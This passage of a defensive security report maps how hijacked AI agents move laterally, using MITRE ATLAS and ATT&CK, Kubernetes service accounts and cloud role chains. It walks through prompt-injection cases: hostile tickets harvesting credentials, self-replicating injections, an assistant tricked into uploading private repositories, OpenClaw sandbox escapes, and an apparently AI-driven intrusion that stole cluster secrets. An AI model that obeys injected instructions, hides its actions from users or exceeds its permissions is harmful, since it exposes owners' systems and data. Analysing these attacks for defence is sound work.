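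| Command and Control | AI Service API (AML.T0096) | Realized | Hides commands in ordinary traffic to an AI service |
| Command and Control | AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114) | Demonstrated | Relays commands through the web page of a public AI assistant |
| Command and Control | Reverse Shell (AML.T0072) | Realized | Has the victim's machine connect to the attacker and accept commands |

AI Agent Tool Invocation appears twice here, and MITRE also links it to Execution. An investigator classifies each call by what it achieved. If the shop's agent restarts the checkout service on an attacker's behalf, the call is Execution. It is also Privilege Escalation if the attacker had no permission to restart anything. It becomes Lateral Movement when it gives the attacker access to a different system. To classify an attack, the investigator therefore needs to know which systems each tool gives access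 to, as well as which tools the agent called.

The July file contains no agent-specific Lateral Movement technique that MITRE considers proven in a real attack. The only Lateral Movement technique rated Realized is phishing, which deceives people. As with Escape to Host, the use of stolen tokens is rated Demonstrated partly because ATLAS has a narrow scope, and ATT&CK has an equivalent entry (T1550.001).

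The rating for tool invocation is probably too low, because MITRE rates Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) as Realized, and that technique requires invoking a tool. Even a corrected rating would not establish that criminals use agents' tools for lateral movement, because MITRE gives each technique one rating for all its tactics.

The entry for Web Session Cookie also appears to contain two mistakes. It lists only Predictive AI as a platform, although the description discusses agent control panels and chat histories, so a search for Agentic AI returns neither it nor Escape to Host. The link to the technique for stealing the cookie goes to AML.T0103 (Deploy AI Agent) instead of AML.T0113.

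The Realized techniques under Command and Control do not require a hijacked agent. For AI Service API, MITRE cites Microsoft's report on SesameOp, a malicious program that received its instructions through an OpenAI API. Ordinary malware can do this on a machine with no agent. AML.T0108 is the only Command and Control technique in which the attacker uses the victim's agent as the remote-control channel, and MITRE notes that the attacker may instruct the agent not to tell its user what it is doing.

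### Routes through credentials, tools, memory and messages

An attacker who controls one agent can move through the cluster or cloud roles, as any intruder could. Agents also add routes through their settings, tools, memory and sometimes other agents they communicate with.

The simplest route is to copy a credential from the agent's settings. MITRE observes that developers often keep keys for databases and cloud services in configuration files because it is convenient, although more secure stores exist. The attacker can then use the key from their own computer, even if the agent is shut down, until the owner revokes it.

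ATLAS would classify stealing this key as Credential Access (AML.T0083) and using it elsewhere as Lateral Movement (AML.T0091.000). If the attacker instead finds an ordinary username and password, logging in with them is Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), which MITRE links to Initial Access and Privilege Escalation but not to Lateral Movement. An attacker could therefore use a stolen password to move from the shop's agent to its customer database, and a careful ATLAS report of the incident might still contain no Lateral Movement technique.

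The Claude Code Action test shows that owners have to check the isolation of every tool an agent can use, not only the most obviously dangerous one. The agent's command tool could run in a sandbox from which the software removed credentials, but its file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox. A hostile GitHub comment could therefore get the agent to read its own program's settings, including the API key billed for its use of the model, and print the key in a disguised form. The researchers demonstrated this in a lab workflow.

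An attacker who uses an agent's connected tools never has to see a credential, because the tool already has one and the attacker only needs the model to request an action. The attacker's access lasts as long as their control of the agent, so stopping the agent helps. However, the owner may not have a complete list of what the agent can reach. MITRE notes in its entry for tool invocation, last revised on 31 July, that an agent can open installed applications indirectly, through links that the operating system handles. This may bypass the usual request for a user's confirmation. It is a greater concern for an agent on an employee's laptop than for the shop's agent, whose pod probably contains few applications to open.

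A malicious tool's description can also change how the model uses a trusted tool, even if the model never calls the malicious one, because the descriptions of all connected tools may sit together in the model's input. If the shop added a currency converter from an untrustworthy source, the converter's description could affect which requests the agent sends to the cluster. MITRE calls this tool shadowing and includes it in a sub-technique of tool poisoning that it rates as Demonstrated.

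Shared memory and documents can carry an instruction between agents that have no direct connection. Suppose the shop also has a refund agent, which reads closed tickets and can issue payments. An attacker who controls the ticket agent has it write a false note in a closed ticket, saying that a manager has approved a large refund. The ticket agent can't issue the refund itself, but the refund agent could do so when it reads the note the next morning.

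The attacker has used one identity to gain control of another, which is lateral movement in the ordinary sense. ATLAS covers the relevant techniques under a different tactic, Persistence, which is about keeping access over time:

- AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) covers planting instructions in the material an agent carries from one task to the next. Its sub-techniques are Memory (AML.T0080.000) and Thread (AML.T0080.001), and all three are rated Demonstrated.
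- RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), also Demonstrated, covers planting text in documents that a model will search.
- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) covers planting it in a data source that a tool reads. It is only Feasible, the lowest rating.
- Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) is Demonstrated. MITRE points out that a change affects every agent that shares the configuration, and it links this technique to Defense Evasion too.

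Persistence is a reasonable choice for some of these. MITRE describes an agent's memory as a database specific to one user, so a false memory would mostly affect that user's later sessions. Persistence fits shared material less well. MITRE's entry for Thread gives the example of an agent in a Slack channel, where one person's malicious message can change how the agent later behaves towards everyone else. Anyone using ATLAS to work out how their agents could infect each other therefore needs the Persistence entries as well as the Lateral Movement ones.

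The last route is a message from one agent to another. The main ATLAS entry for it is LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061), which is rated Demonstrated and again falls under Persistence. The attacker writes an injection that tells the model to repeat the injection in its output. A second model that reads the output and follows the injection will repeat it too, and the injection can keep spreading as long as models read one another's output. Attackers usually combine the self-copying text with another instruction, such as one to leak data.

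Another case study (AML.CS0066) shows part of how this might work across organisations. Researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. The instructions planted false memories, and ChatGPT used its connected tools to collect messages from the mailbox. It also gathered the email addresses of potential further targets. ChatGPT sent the stolen data out through requests from OpenAI's machines, so these requests would not have appeared in the network logs of the victim's company.

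None of the techniques under Lateral Movement describes one agent giving another a false order. An attacker who controls the ticket agent might use it to request a change from a deployment agent, in a single message that does not replicate itself. Phishing is similar but targets people. According to MITRE (2026), the first attack rehearsals in the Secure AI project included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Companies could run their own version with two agents to see whether an injected order passes from one to the other.

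### What the OpenClaw investigation found

MITRE's February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is its most detailed study of how these techniques combine. It covers four cases from a ten-day period, all of them the work of security researchers.

On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. The agent's configuration file gave access to credentials for the applications it worked with. The researcher could also run the agent's skills (add-on packages) through the chat window, which led to full administrative control inside the container. Like the exposed kagent, the agent accepted instructions from anyone who connected.

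The next case, dated 26 January, involved ClawdHub, a site where developers share skills. Researchers published a skill with a hidden malicious prompt that could run any code on the user's computer. They also used flaws in the site's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. It is unclear from this account whether real users downloaded the skill that many times or the researchers inflated the counter, so the figure is not a reliable count of victims.

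In the 1 February case, clicking a link opened a web page that connected to the OpenClaw software on the user's own computer and changed the agent's configuration. The page could turn off confirmation requests and make commands run on the computer itself instead of in the sandbox. The attack took milliseconds and exploited a flaw listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2026-25253. ATLAS gives this same route as its example of Escape to Host.

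In the final case, on 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put a prompt injection in a web page. The text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input, and the model silently called a tool that could run commands without restriction. The resulting script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts. The researchers could then send the agent new commands from a remote server, which corresponds to AI Agent (AML.T0108) under Command and Control.

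MITRE found that the most common techniques across the cases were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls techniques like these chokepoints. The agent's configuration is a good candidate for a chokepoint because, if incoming content could not change the agent's settings, the link attack would not have escaped the sandbox in the way described, and HiddenLayer would probably not have kept control of the agent. At the time, MITRE listed its mitigation for configuration changes as still under investigation.

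"Likeliest" is a strong word for this evidence. The four findings, all about one product, reflect what researchers chose to examine, and criminals may choose differently. MITRE also used maturity ratings to judge how likely an attack is in the real world, which the ratings do not measure.

MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but does not identify them. Five techniques in the ATLAS data file have creation dates from 28 to 30 January and may be among the seven: Deploy AI Agent, Escape to Host, AI Agent, and two for exploiting software flaws. Some of these match the cases well, but this is a guess because only Escape to Host appears in the investigation's own table of techniques. The word "unique" is also hard to accept, because MITRE adds that people had demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere, and the ATLAS entries apply to agents or computer systems in general.

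Criminals have attacked OpenClaw's users too, with more conventional malware. In February, according to Help Net Security, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found malicious skills that posed as legitimate automation packages but contained backdoors, password stealers, and remote-access tools. ATLAS rates the publication of poisoned agent tools (AML.T0115.002) as Realized. However, MITRE says that a package that only delivers conventional malware may not count as tool poisoning, because it does not subvert how the tool works for the agent. By that standard, some of these skills were ordinary malware and are little evidence of whether criminals can steer an agent.

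In March, Mandiant responded to incidents in which a group it calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, had compromised software supply chains and stolen credentials for AI services. Help Net Security reports that the group's methods included prompt injection against AI coding assistants and against security scanners that use language models. Unlike the OpenClaw cases, this is evidence of criminals trying to steer other people's agents. It does not show how often the injections worked or whether the group moved to other systems through an assistant.

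The ATLAS ratings do not clearly reflect these attacks. In the July file, direct prompt injection is rated Realized, while indirect injection is still rated Demonstrated. If UNC6780 hid its instructions in code or documents that the assistants read, the rating for indirect injection may be out of date.

### An assistant that needed no stolen credentials

In one test of a client's defences, Mandiant showed what an attacker can do with an agent's valid permissions. The target was an internal AI assistant that managed code repositories and the pipelines that build and deploy software. Help Net Security reports that the testers convinced the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository that they controlled. Because GitHub was on the list of approved sites, the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal repositories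 and upload them to the testers' account.

The testers gave the assistant a credential and did not need to steal one. The assistant had permission to read the repositories and contact GitHub, and the company presumably had good reasons for allowing both. The weakness was that approving a website also approved every account on it, including strangers' accounts.

In ATLAS terms, the false story about a security test is direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000), and it might also count as a jailbreak if it overcame a refusal. Copying the repositories is Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001), and uploading them is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086). The result can be explained without any Credential Access or Privilege Escalation technique, so an alert for stolen tokens or unusual permissions would probably have missed it.

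The test is not clearly lateral movement, because the testers obtained copies of data and there is no report that they took control of another system. They may have been close to doing so. MITRE expects attackers to find credentials in code repositories, among other places, and an assistant that manages deployment pipelines might be able to change what a company runs in production.

This was a single test, and Mandiant chose which tests to write about. Help Net Security says that prompt injection remains a primary way into the corporate AI systems Mandiant tests, alongside wrong file permissions and weak access controls, but gives no success rate. The test shows that valid permissions can be enough for an attack to succeed, but not how many assistants would have refused.

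### The shop's ticket agent in ATLAS terms

We can now label each step of the attack on the shop. In this version, the attacker first uses a ticket to learn about the agent's tools and ends by entering another system, the shop's payment service.

| What happens | Technique | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker learns from a job advert that an agent answers tickets | Search Open Websites/Domains (AML.T0095) | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated |
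| The attacker submits a ticket that contains hostile instructions | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Initial Access | Demonstrated |
| The model follows the instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Execution | Demonstrated |
| The agent lists its tools in a reply | Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001) | Discovery | Demonstrated |
| The agent reads the passwords and tokens in its namespace | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | Credential Access | Demonstrated |
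| The agent puts them in its answer to the ticket | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Exfiltration | Realized |
| The attacker uses a stolen token to enter the payment service | Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000) | Lateral Movement | Demonstrated |

Each rating applies to one technique, so a table of Demonstrated steps does not mean that anyone has demonstrated the whole attack. An attacker would need every step to work, and the agent might refuse at several of them. AML.T0086 is rated Realized, but MITRE defines it to include both legitimate tools that an attacker misuses through prompt injection and tools that are themselves malicious. The malicious email tool that Koi reported is the second kind, so it does not prove that criminals have stolen passwords through an injected support ticket.

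The ATLAS label for reading the passwords describes only the agent's part. In the cluster, the same event is a service account requesting stored secrets, and what else that account could do depends on how Kubernetes is configured.

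## What can a compromised agent do inside a Kubernetes cluster?

An attacker who takes over an agent starts in one process in one container. The rest of the cluster lies behind several boundaries: the process, the container, the node, the namespace and the cluster itself. These boundaries are not strictly nested. Pods from several namespaces often share a node, because a node is a machine and a namespace exists only in the API server's records.

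An attacker who controls the agent can break out of its container to reach the host machine, or use its service account to send requests to the API server. Defending against both requires strong container isolation to guard against escape and a narrow role to limit what the service account can do through the API server.

### The boundaries and how attackers cross them

The table below lists common ways past each boundary and the ATT&CK technique that covers each one. The technique names and numbers predate version 20, so a security team should check them against the October release before using them to label detection rules.

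| Boundary | What lets an agent cross it | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A tool that can read any file in the container | Steal Application Access Token (T1528) |
| Container | Permission to run commands in other pods | Container Administration Command (T1609) |
| Node | A privileged container, access to the host's files or container controls, or a kernel flaw | Escape to Host (T1611) |
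| Node | Permission to create pods, if no policy forbids privileged ones | Deploy Container (T1610), followed by T1611 |
| Namespace | A role that can read secrets in every namespace | Unsecured Credentials: Container API (T1552.007) |
| Cluster | Permission to change roles or bindings without the usual limits | Account Manipulation: Additional Container Cluster Roles (T1098.006) |

Container and Resource Discovery (T1613) is not in the table because listing pods and nodes does not cross a boundary. An attacker is likely to list them at every stage to find the weakest boundary.

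An agent's tools determine whether an attacker who hijacks it can read files in its container. The online shop's ticket agent can only handle tickets and send requests to the cluster, so its attacker cannot open files. An attacker who hijacks a coding agent usually can, and one of those files holds the service account token. The ticket agent's attacker doesn't need to read the token to use it, because the agent's cluster tool sends it with every request.

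An attacker can get into other containers by using a permission that lets administrators run commands inside running pods for troubleshooting. IT-Connect's *Kubernetes refuse de patcher cette faille de type RCE* describes how the security researcher Graham Helton found that read access to nodes/proxy, a resource that monitoring tools use to collect measurements, also allows its holder to run commands in any pod in the cluster. He counted 69 affected Helm charts (installation packages for Kubernetes), including charts for Prometheus, Datadog and Grafana. The Kubernetes security team replied in January 2026 that this was intended behaviour and that it would not issue a CVE number, the identifier that public registers use for known flaws. A scanner that only checks for CVE numbers will therefore miss the problem, and an administrator reading the role will see what looks like a harmless right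 to view data.

The boundary between container and node is only as strong as the kernel that all the node's containers share. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites the security company Depthfirst's count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. Depthfirst concludes that containers are no longer a security boundary at all. The count overstates the danger because it covers every kind of kernel flaw, including many that can't be used to escape a container. CVE-2026-72018, which the article describes, requires network administration rights that an ordinary container does not have. However, an attacker needs only one flaw that works on an unpatched node.

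An attacker who reaches a node can usually read the tokens of the other pods running there. The access these tokens give depends on which pods they belong to. In older research, Palo Alto Networks found that 62.5% of the Kubernetes platforms it reviewed placed powerful credentials on every node. In half of the platforms, one container escape was enough to take over the whole cluster. Vendors may have narrowed these permissions since, but an attacker who controls a node can still take over the cluster if any pod on it has an account that can administer the cluster.

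Namespaces do not isolate an agent by themselves. An agent's ability to act in other namespaces depends on how an administrator bound its role. Binding the role within one namespace limits the agent to that namespace, but a change as small as one line in a configuration file can bind the same role cluster-wide and let the agent act in every namespace.

### Why the service account matters most

A service account token is a bearer credential, meaning whoever holds it can use it. The API server checks that the token is genuine and still valid, but not which program sent it. A request from the shop's agent looks the same as one from malware in the agent's container.

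If one of the account's roles permits the request, the server carries it out without checking the reason for it or whether the account has ever requested the shop's passwords before.

Administrators often misjudge how much a role allows, because permissions combine. Suppose the shop lets its agent create pods but not read secrets. Anyone who creates a pod can choose which of the namespace's service accounts it runs under, so an attacker could have the agent start a pod under a more powerful account and then act through that pod. Permission to create pods therefore gives the agent roughly the same access as the most powerful account in its namespace, even though the agent's role does not mention that account.

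IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube* presents a tool for finding such combinations. It draws the cluster as a graph, with accounts, roles, pods and secrets as points and their relationships as lines, so that a defender can trace a path from one compromised pod to full control of the cluster. IBM argues that existing scanners list risky permissions one at a time and leave people to work out how they connect. In this report's terms, the tool calculates only the Kubernetes objects in the reachable set, so it would not show that a password in a secret also opens the shop's bank account.

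A few permissions are nearly equivalent to full control on their own. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-70496 search-v2-operator* (2026) describes a component whose role allowed it to impersonate other users, rewrite access rules and approve certificate requests. Impersonation gives an account another user's permissions, and an account that can rewrite access rules may be able to grant itself new ones. Certificates are another way to prove an identity to the API server. Red Hat rated the flaw as high severity and described the role as equivalent to a cluster administrator's. These permissions are the first to look for when reviewing an agent's role.

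An intrusion at a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025 shows how useful one token can be to an attacker. *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments*, an April 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, links the intrusion to a campaign by Slow Pisces, a North Korean state group also known as Lazarus. The attackers deceived a developer with a targeted message and took over the developer's workstation, which had an active session with the exchange's cloud provider. They used the session to start a malicious pod in the production cluster.

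Through the pod, the attackers got the token of a management account that the exchange used for automated deployment. They used that account to list secrets, interact with workloads in several namespaces and leave a backdoor in a production pod. From there they moved into the exchange's wider cloud systems and eventually stole millions in cryptocurrency. The account could already act across the cluster, so they did not need to break out of a container.

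This attack did not involve an AI agent, but an agent that deploys software would need an account much like this one. An attacker who hijacked the agent could do without the phishing, the compromised workstation and the malicious pod.

### How often attackers steal tokens

Unit 42 reports that attackers' operations involving Kubernetes, including token theft, rose by 282% in a year. More than 78% of this activity targeted the information technology sector. Unit 42 also found suspicious activity related to possible token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025.

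These figures come from the vendor's telemetry, which covers only its customers and records only what its products flag. The increase could partly reflect new customers or better detection. The 22% figure counts "suspicious activity" related to "potential" theft, not confirmed token theft. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (van Klinken, 2026) describes the growth as a rise in attack attempts, but Unit 42's phrase is "threat actor operations", which might include successful attacks. The direction of the trend is believable, but the shop could not use these numbers to estimate its own risk.

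Van Klinken also cites research by the security company Wiz, which found that attackers target a new cluster on Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service within 18 minutes on average, and one on Amazon's within 28 minutes. Attacks this fast probably come from automated scans rather than from people interested in the particular company. An agent exposed by mistake may therefore be attacked before an administrator fixes the error.

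Current versions of Kubernetes give each pod a service account token that expires and that stops working when the pod is deleted. The same article's statement that these tokens are typically valid indefinitely is out of date, although older versions did create tokens without an expiry date and some clusters still have them. As with temporary cloud credentials, these limits do little against an attacker who is still inside the running pod.

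### Operators and the permissions they accumulate

A Kubernetes operator is a program that administers other software in the cluster, for example by creating, backing up and upgrading databases. Most operators don't use a language model. Many clusters contain operators with more power than the clusters' owners would knowingly give an agent. An attacker who controls an agent may be able to take over an operator's account or get the operator to act on the agent's behalf.

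Yakim (2026), in *OperTraitors*, describes how Unit 42 audited operators for excess permissions. Unit 42 built a tool, OperTraitor, that collects operators' permissions from local installations and from OperatorHub, a public catalogue. A language model compares these permissions with each operator's documented function, and the tool turns the difference into a risk score. Yakim reports that the catalogue contains abandoned and overly permissive components, and that developers frequently grant wildcard permissions, which cover every action or every kind of resource, so that installation goes smoothly.

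The method is a sensible way to decide which operators to examine first, but the score depends on the quality of the documentation. If a developer forgot to document a function, the permission it requires will look excessive. Users should check a poor score by hand before removing permissions from an operator that manages production databases.

One of the audit's results held up as a formal vulnerability, CVE-2026-6389, a flaw in IBM's Turbonomic platform with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-6389*, versions 8.16.0 to 8.17.6 of a component called the prometurbo agent could read every secret in the cluster. ("Agent" here has its older meaning of a small program that reports to a larger system.) The excessive permissions determine how much an attacker can access after taking over the component or its account by some other means.

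An independent scan suggests that broad permissions are common. RBAC Atlas (2026), an automated index, examined 257 open-source Kubernetes projects in June and found that 171 had at least one permission it classed as a critical risk. Another 54 requested no permissions, so about 84% of the projects that requested any had a critical one. The ratings don't account for whether a project needs a permission, so a backup tool with a good reason to read secrets would probably still count. The scan therefore measures how much an attacker could gain from these projects' accounts, but it does not show that the 171 projects have permissions they don't need.

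AI platforms have the same problem. According to a Red Hat bug report about its operator for data science pipelines, anyone who can run code in the operator's pod or obtain its token effectively controls the entire cluster. The operator could run commands in pods in every namespace and create cluster-wide role bindings. The proposed fix removes several permissions it never needed. A separate flaw, now resolved, could have leaked the token by exposing files in the pod, and combined with the operator's permissions, that leak would have given an attacker control of the cluster.

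An attacker may not need to take over the operator. A vulnerable operator can act as a confused deputy, using its cluster-wide permissions to fulfill a request without checking whether a requester confined to one namespace is entitled to the result. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025), a study of how operators handle requests that refer to other namespaces, found that over 14% of operators potentially allow a user to cross the namespace boundary. When the paper was submitted, the researchers' disclosures to developers had led to seven confirmations and six CVE numbers.

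Elastic, which makes search software, disclosed an example in its own operator. A user with access to one namespace could get the operator to copy a secret from another namespace into a place where the user could read it, even though the user's own role did not allow them to read the original.

The same thing can happen in security software. Kyverno, a widely used program, checks requests to the API server against a company's security policies, which requires extensive permissions. Cohen's *How a URL Parser Differential Broke Kyverno’s Namespace Isolation* reports a flaw that let a user restricted to one namespace reach data in others. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Akamai, where Cohen works, found vulnerable copies in 4% of the enterprise networks in its telemetry. Version 1.19.2 fixes the flaw.

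These cases mean that a carefully scoped role may not be enough to contain the shop's ticket agent. If the agent can create or edit the objects that an operator reads, it can also trigger whatever the operator does in response. A review of only the agent's own service account would miss this.

Yakim expects excessive permissions to become a more serious problem as companies replace conventional operators with AI-driven ones, which choose their own actions. The prediction is reasonable, because a conventional operator that has permission to delete a database but no code for doing so will not delete it unless someone first takes control of the operator. A prompt might be enough to make an AI-driven operator with the same permission delete the database.

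### Agent platforms without a login

The kagent framework, which does not require a login by default, is already close to what Yakim has in mind. According to Microsoft, its standard installation runs several agents as services in the cluster. If an administrator exposed them to the internet, a stranger could cross all the boundaries in a single conversation, because the agents' accounts already have the necessary permissions.

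Microsoft showed that an attacker could steal the Azure OpenAI API keys that kagent keeps in Kubernetes secrets. The keys were encoded, not encrypted, so anyone who can read a secret can decode it. Microsoft also warns that intruders could collect credentials from other workloads and add malicious models and agents to kagent. They could also ask for privileged pods, which might help them move into the company's cloud account. A malicious agent would be particularly hard to find because it would run among legitimate ones.

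An attacker might be able to reach an unprotected kagent from inside the cluster, even if it is not exposed to the internet. Pods can normally connect to one another, so breaking into an unrelated pod, perhaps an old web application with no useful permissions, could be enough to send requests to kagent. Microsoft's warning is about internet exposure and does not report a case like this. But administrators who rely on kagent being private by default should also consider what else runs in the cluster.

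AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's tool for building groups of cooperating agents, also comes without a login but is not public by default. Copies that users had exposed showed API keys for AI services in plain text. Microsoft reports actual attacks on only one of the three, Mage AI, the pipeline platform whose default installation was open to the internet.

Microsoft does not state how many systems its percentages are based on. Its 15% figure for unauthenticated MCP servers could come from dozens of servers or many thousands, and its misconfiguration estimate has the same weakness. The individual cases do not depend on these figures, and any administrator can check whether their own installation requires a login.

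### The intrusion that Sysdig attributes to an AI agent

On 29 May 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an intruder break out of a container, read credentials on the host and copy secrets from a Kubernetes cluster. In *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, Clark (2026) attributes the whole operation to an attacker's AI agent and calls it the first such case Sysdig has seen.

The intruder got in through marimo, an open-source notebook for writing and running Python code. The notebook's built-in terminal lacked a login check, so outsiders could open a command line inside its container. Clark gives no technique numbers, but the stages correspond quite closely to ATT&CK entries.

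| Stage | What the intruder achieved | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Ran commands in the notebook's container | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) |
| Survey | Learned which routes out of the container were open | Container and Resource Discovery (T1613) |
| Break-out | Started privileged containers with access to the host | Deploy Container (T1610), Escape to Host (T1611) |
| Host credentials | Read password hashes and a private login key | OS Credential Dumping (T1003), Unsecured Credentials (T1552) |
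| Token theft | Read the notebook's service account token | Steal Application Access Token (T1528) |
| Secrets | Used the token to read stored secrets through the API server | Unsecured Credentials: Container API (T1552.007) |

The intruder broke out through a configuration mistake: the notebook's container had access to the interface that controls the host's containers. Anyone who can use that interface can start a new container with any privileges they like, and this is one of the routes MITRE describes in T1611. The intruder also tested for Copy Fail, one of the kernel flaws disclosed in 2026, but a patch or setting had closed that route. This didn't prevent the break-out, because the container interface was still available.

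Even if the company had isolated the notebook's container perfectly, the intruder would still have obtained the secrets, because the token inside the container had a role that could list and read them. A narrower role would have protected the secrets, but it would not have stopped the intruder from breaking out to the host.

The published request covers only the default namespace, so the evidence does not show that the intruder reached other namespaces, although Clark writes that the intruder took all the cluster's secrets. The theft was still serious because the secrets included database passwords, an OpenAI API key and AWS keys.

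#### How strong is the evidence for an agent?

Clark's best evidence of a language model is that the intruder's software requested an address referred to by a marker planted in an error message. Clark argues that a person would have skipped the text, and that only a program that treats everything it reads as meaningful would have acted on it. Clark does not give the marker's wording. If it was an instruction in ordinary language, the request is good evidence of a language model, and the defenders had successfully used a prompt injection against the attacker. The evidence is weaker if the marker was little more than a link, because simple crawling programs follow links too.

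The intruder's terminal software also repeated a hidden directive that a person would not have seen on screen. This indicates that a program was reading the raw output, but that program could have been a conventional script.

The commands looked mechanical. The intruder first sent harmless text to test its method of delivering code, and it labelled each part of the output so that software could separate the results. Sysdig has seen similar labels in other operations that it attributes to language models. But careful programmers also test their tools and label their output, and models presumably learned these habits from them.

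According to Clark, each of the intruder's attempts to gain further access was different and depended on what the previous one had returned. This is harder to explain with a fixed script, but a script can have branches prepared in advance, and a person can read the results and choose which script to run next.

The evidence makes automation almost certain and a language model likely, but it gives weaker support to Clark's statement that no human was in the loop. Someone may have picked the target, or watched the results and occasionally stepped in, without leaving any trace in these commands. Clark says the attack ran "at machine speed" but gives no timings. Timings would have helped settle the question, because a person needs at least a few seconds to read a page of output. Clark's claim is still plausible, given what agents can do. About six weeks later, according to SC Media's *Dead drops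 in public*, the agent that broke into Hugging Face went from one Kubernetes pod to administrator rights in several clusters.

The planted bait shows that somebody had prepared the notebook to watch for intruders, so the notebook may have been a decoy, although Clark does not say so. An attack on a decoy would be just as valid as evidence about the attacker. But if it was a decoy, the stolen secrets may have been worthless, and Sysdig would have chosen the exposed container controls and the overly permissive role itself. The case would then not show how often real companies make both mistakes in the same place.

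The victim in this intrusion was running a notebook rather than an agent, and the attacker's agent, if there was one, was working as intended. The case still suggests that a model with a command line and a service account token can reach the host and the secrets on its own, using known techniques, if the configuration allows it. The Amazon keys among those secrets would also work outside the cluster, where Kubernetes roles have no effect.

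## What can a compromised agent do through a cloud provider's control plane?

Kubernetes roles limit what an identity can do in a cluster, but the online shop also rents storage, databases and backups, which it manages through the cloud provider's APIs. An attacker who gets a cloud credential from the shop's agent can usually call those APIs from any computer and do whatever the credential's permissions allow.

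### How a workload gets temporary credentials

The ticket agent reads the checkout logs using a cloud role that an administrator has attached to its pod. The pod exchanges its service account token for temporary credentials. A program on a virtual machine usually gets these credentials from the instance metadata service, an internal web address that gives a running machine information about itself.

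The program uses the temporary key to sign its request for the logs, and the storage service checks the role's permissions before returning them.

The metadata service normally responds to any program on the machine that can reach it. If a hijacked agent has a tool that runs code or fetches any web address, the attacker may be able to use that tool to collect the machine's credentials. ATT&CK classifies this as Unsecured Credentials: Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005). According to AWS's *Unsecured Credentials*, a copy of the ATT&CK entry, the service can also expose start-up scripts that contain further secrets.

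The ticket agent has no such tool, so an attacker could misuse the role only through the agent's tools. With a stolen key, the attacker could use every permission in the role until the key expired. ATT&CK classifies the use of a stolen cloud identity as Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts (T1078.004).

### Finding out what a credential opens

An attacker with an unfamiliar credential has to find out what it gives access to. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cloud Service Discovery* (2019) (T1526) covers identifying which services an organisation uses, including its security and logging services. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cloud Infrastructure Discovery* (2020) (T1580) covers listing the machines, databases and storage buckets within those services. Learning that the shop uses a managed database service would be T1526, and listing its customer databases would be T1580.

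MITRE considers T1526 hard to prevent because the attacker uses normal features of the system, but for the similar T1580 it recommends limiting who has permission to list infrastructure. The advice for T1580 is more useful to the shop. An agent that reads one set of logs doesn't need to list every database in the account, and removing that permission would at least slow down an attacker.

### How one role leads to another

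A temporary credential may allow its holder to get another one. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, each role has a policy that states who may take it on. Suppose the ticket agent's role can take on a maintenance role, which can take on an administrator role. An attacker could then become an administrator with two requests, even though the agent's own role has no administrator permissions. This sequence is called a role chain. The agent's reachable set includes everything that any role in the chain can read or change.

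ATT&CK covers this under Temporary Elevated Cloud Access (T1548.005). MITRE ATT&CK describes several mechanisms that an attacker could misuse:

- Just-in-time access lets an account request an extra role for a limited period. Some companies require a person to approve the request, and others grant it automatically.
- Impersonation lets one account act with another's permissions. On Google Cloud, for example, one role allows its holder to create temporary tokens for a service account.
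- Role passing lets a user attach a role to a machine or program. The user never takes on the role directly but can have the machine or program use it on their behalf.

Reviewers can easily miss role passing because the user's own permissions may look limited. Similarly, in Kubernetes, an agent that can create pods can run one under a more powerful service account.

An attacker with enough permissions can also make lasting changes. MITRE ATT&CK's Privilege Escalation techniques include Additional Cloud Credentials (T1098.001), where attackers add their own keys to an account, and Additional Cloud Roles (T1098.003), where they add permissions to an account they control. A new permanent key works until someone finds and revokes it, whereas a stolen temporary key stops working within hours.

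### Why the attacker needs no network path

In the cloud, an attacker who controls one machine can act on another by sending a request to the provider's API, and the provider carries out the action. In a conventional network, the attacker would need a connection to the second machine, and a firewall could block that connection.

Suppose the shop's firewall blocks all traffic between the agent's pod and the customer database. If the agent's role has the necessary permissions, an attacker can ask the provider to copy the database and share the copy with an outside account, or to change the firewall rule. Neither request travels from the pod to the database, so the firewall can't block either one.

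The attacker still has to reach the API, and a company can restrict the networks from which a credential works. An attacker with only the database's password would also need an ordinary connection to the database. But a diagram of the shop's network would not show its role chains, so defenders also need a map of permissions.

### The AWS intrusion of November 2025

On 28 November 2025, Sysdig observed an attacker gain administrator rights in an AWS account in less than ten minutes. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs the attack from AWS's audit log.

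The attacker found access keys in public storage buckets that held documents for a RAG system. The buckets had names typical of AI tools, and the attacker had been searching for such names. The keys belonged to a user that the victim had probably created to automate work with Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted AI models. That user could read settings across much of the account and change the code of Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on request.

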